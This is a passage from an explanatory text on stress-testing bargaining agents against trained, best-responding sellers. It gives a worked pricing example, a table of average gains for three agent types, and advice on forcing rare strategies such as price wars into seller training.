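5. Repeat the measurement with prices drawn from a fixed distribution, and again with the agent's memory erased after every deal.

An agent that does equally badly with and without its memory has a bargaining problem that EEP won't fix.

Running the test on simple learning rules can show whether it works. Suppose 60% of users value the item at 0.2 and 40% value it at 0.4. The best fixed price is about 0.2, which leaves users an average gain of 0.08. Okumura's theorems predict the following results for a long enough horizon. EEP keeps its gain because a price rise after the test would end the trade, so the seller does best to charge about 0.2 throughout.

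| Agent | Average gain at a fixed price of 0.2 | Average gain against the best-responding seller |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays out | 0 | 0 |
| No-regret learner | About 0.08 | About 0 |
| EEP | About 0.08 | About 0.08 |

Both columns matter, because an agent that never buys loses nothing to the trained seller but is useless. If the trained seller can't push the no-regret learner's gain close to zero, the developer should improve the seller before trusting a good result for any other agent.

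A trained seller can also miss attacks that it rarely tries. Tran and Yu's models never learned the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, even though it would have been profitable. Each of the nine main training runs tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu forced a price war into one response in ten, every run learned it. Giving items away for hundreds of rounds is another costly first step that a seller in training would seldom take by chance. Developers should force free items, long tests at a single price and slow price rises into the seller's training, and report the agent's lowest gain against any seller they trained.
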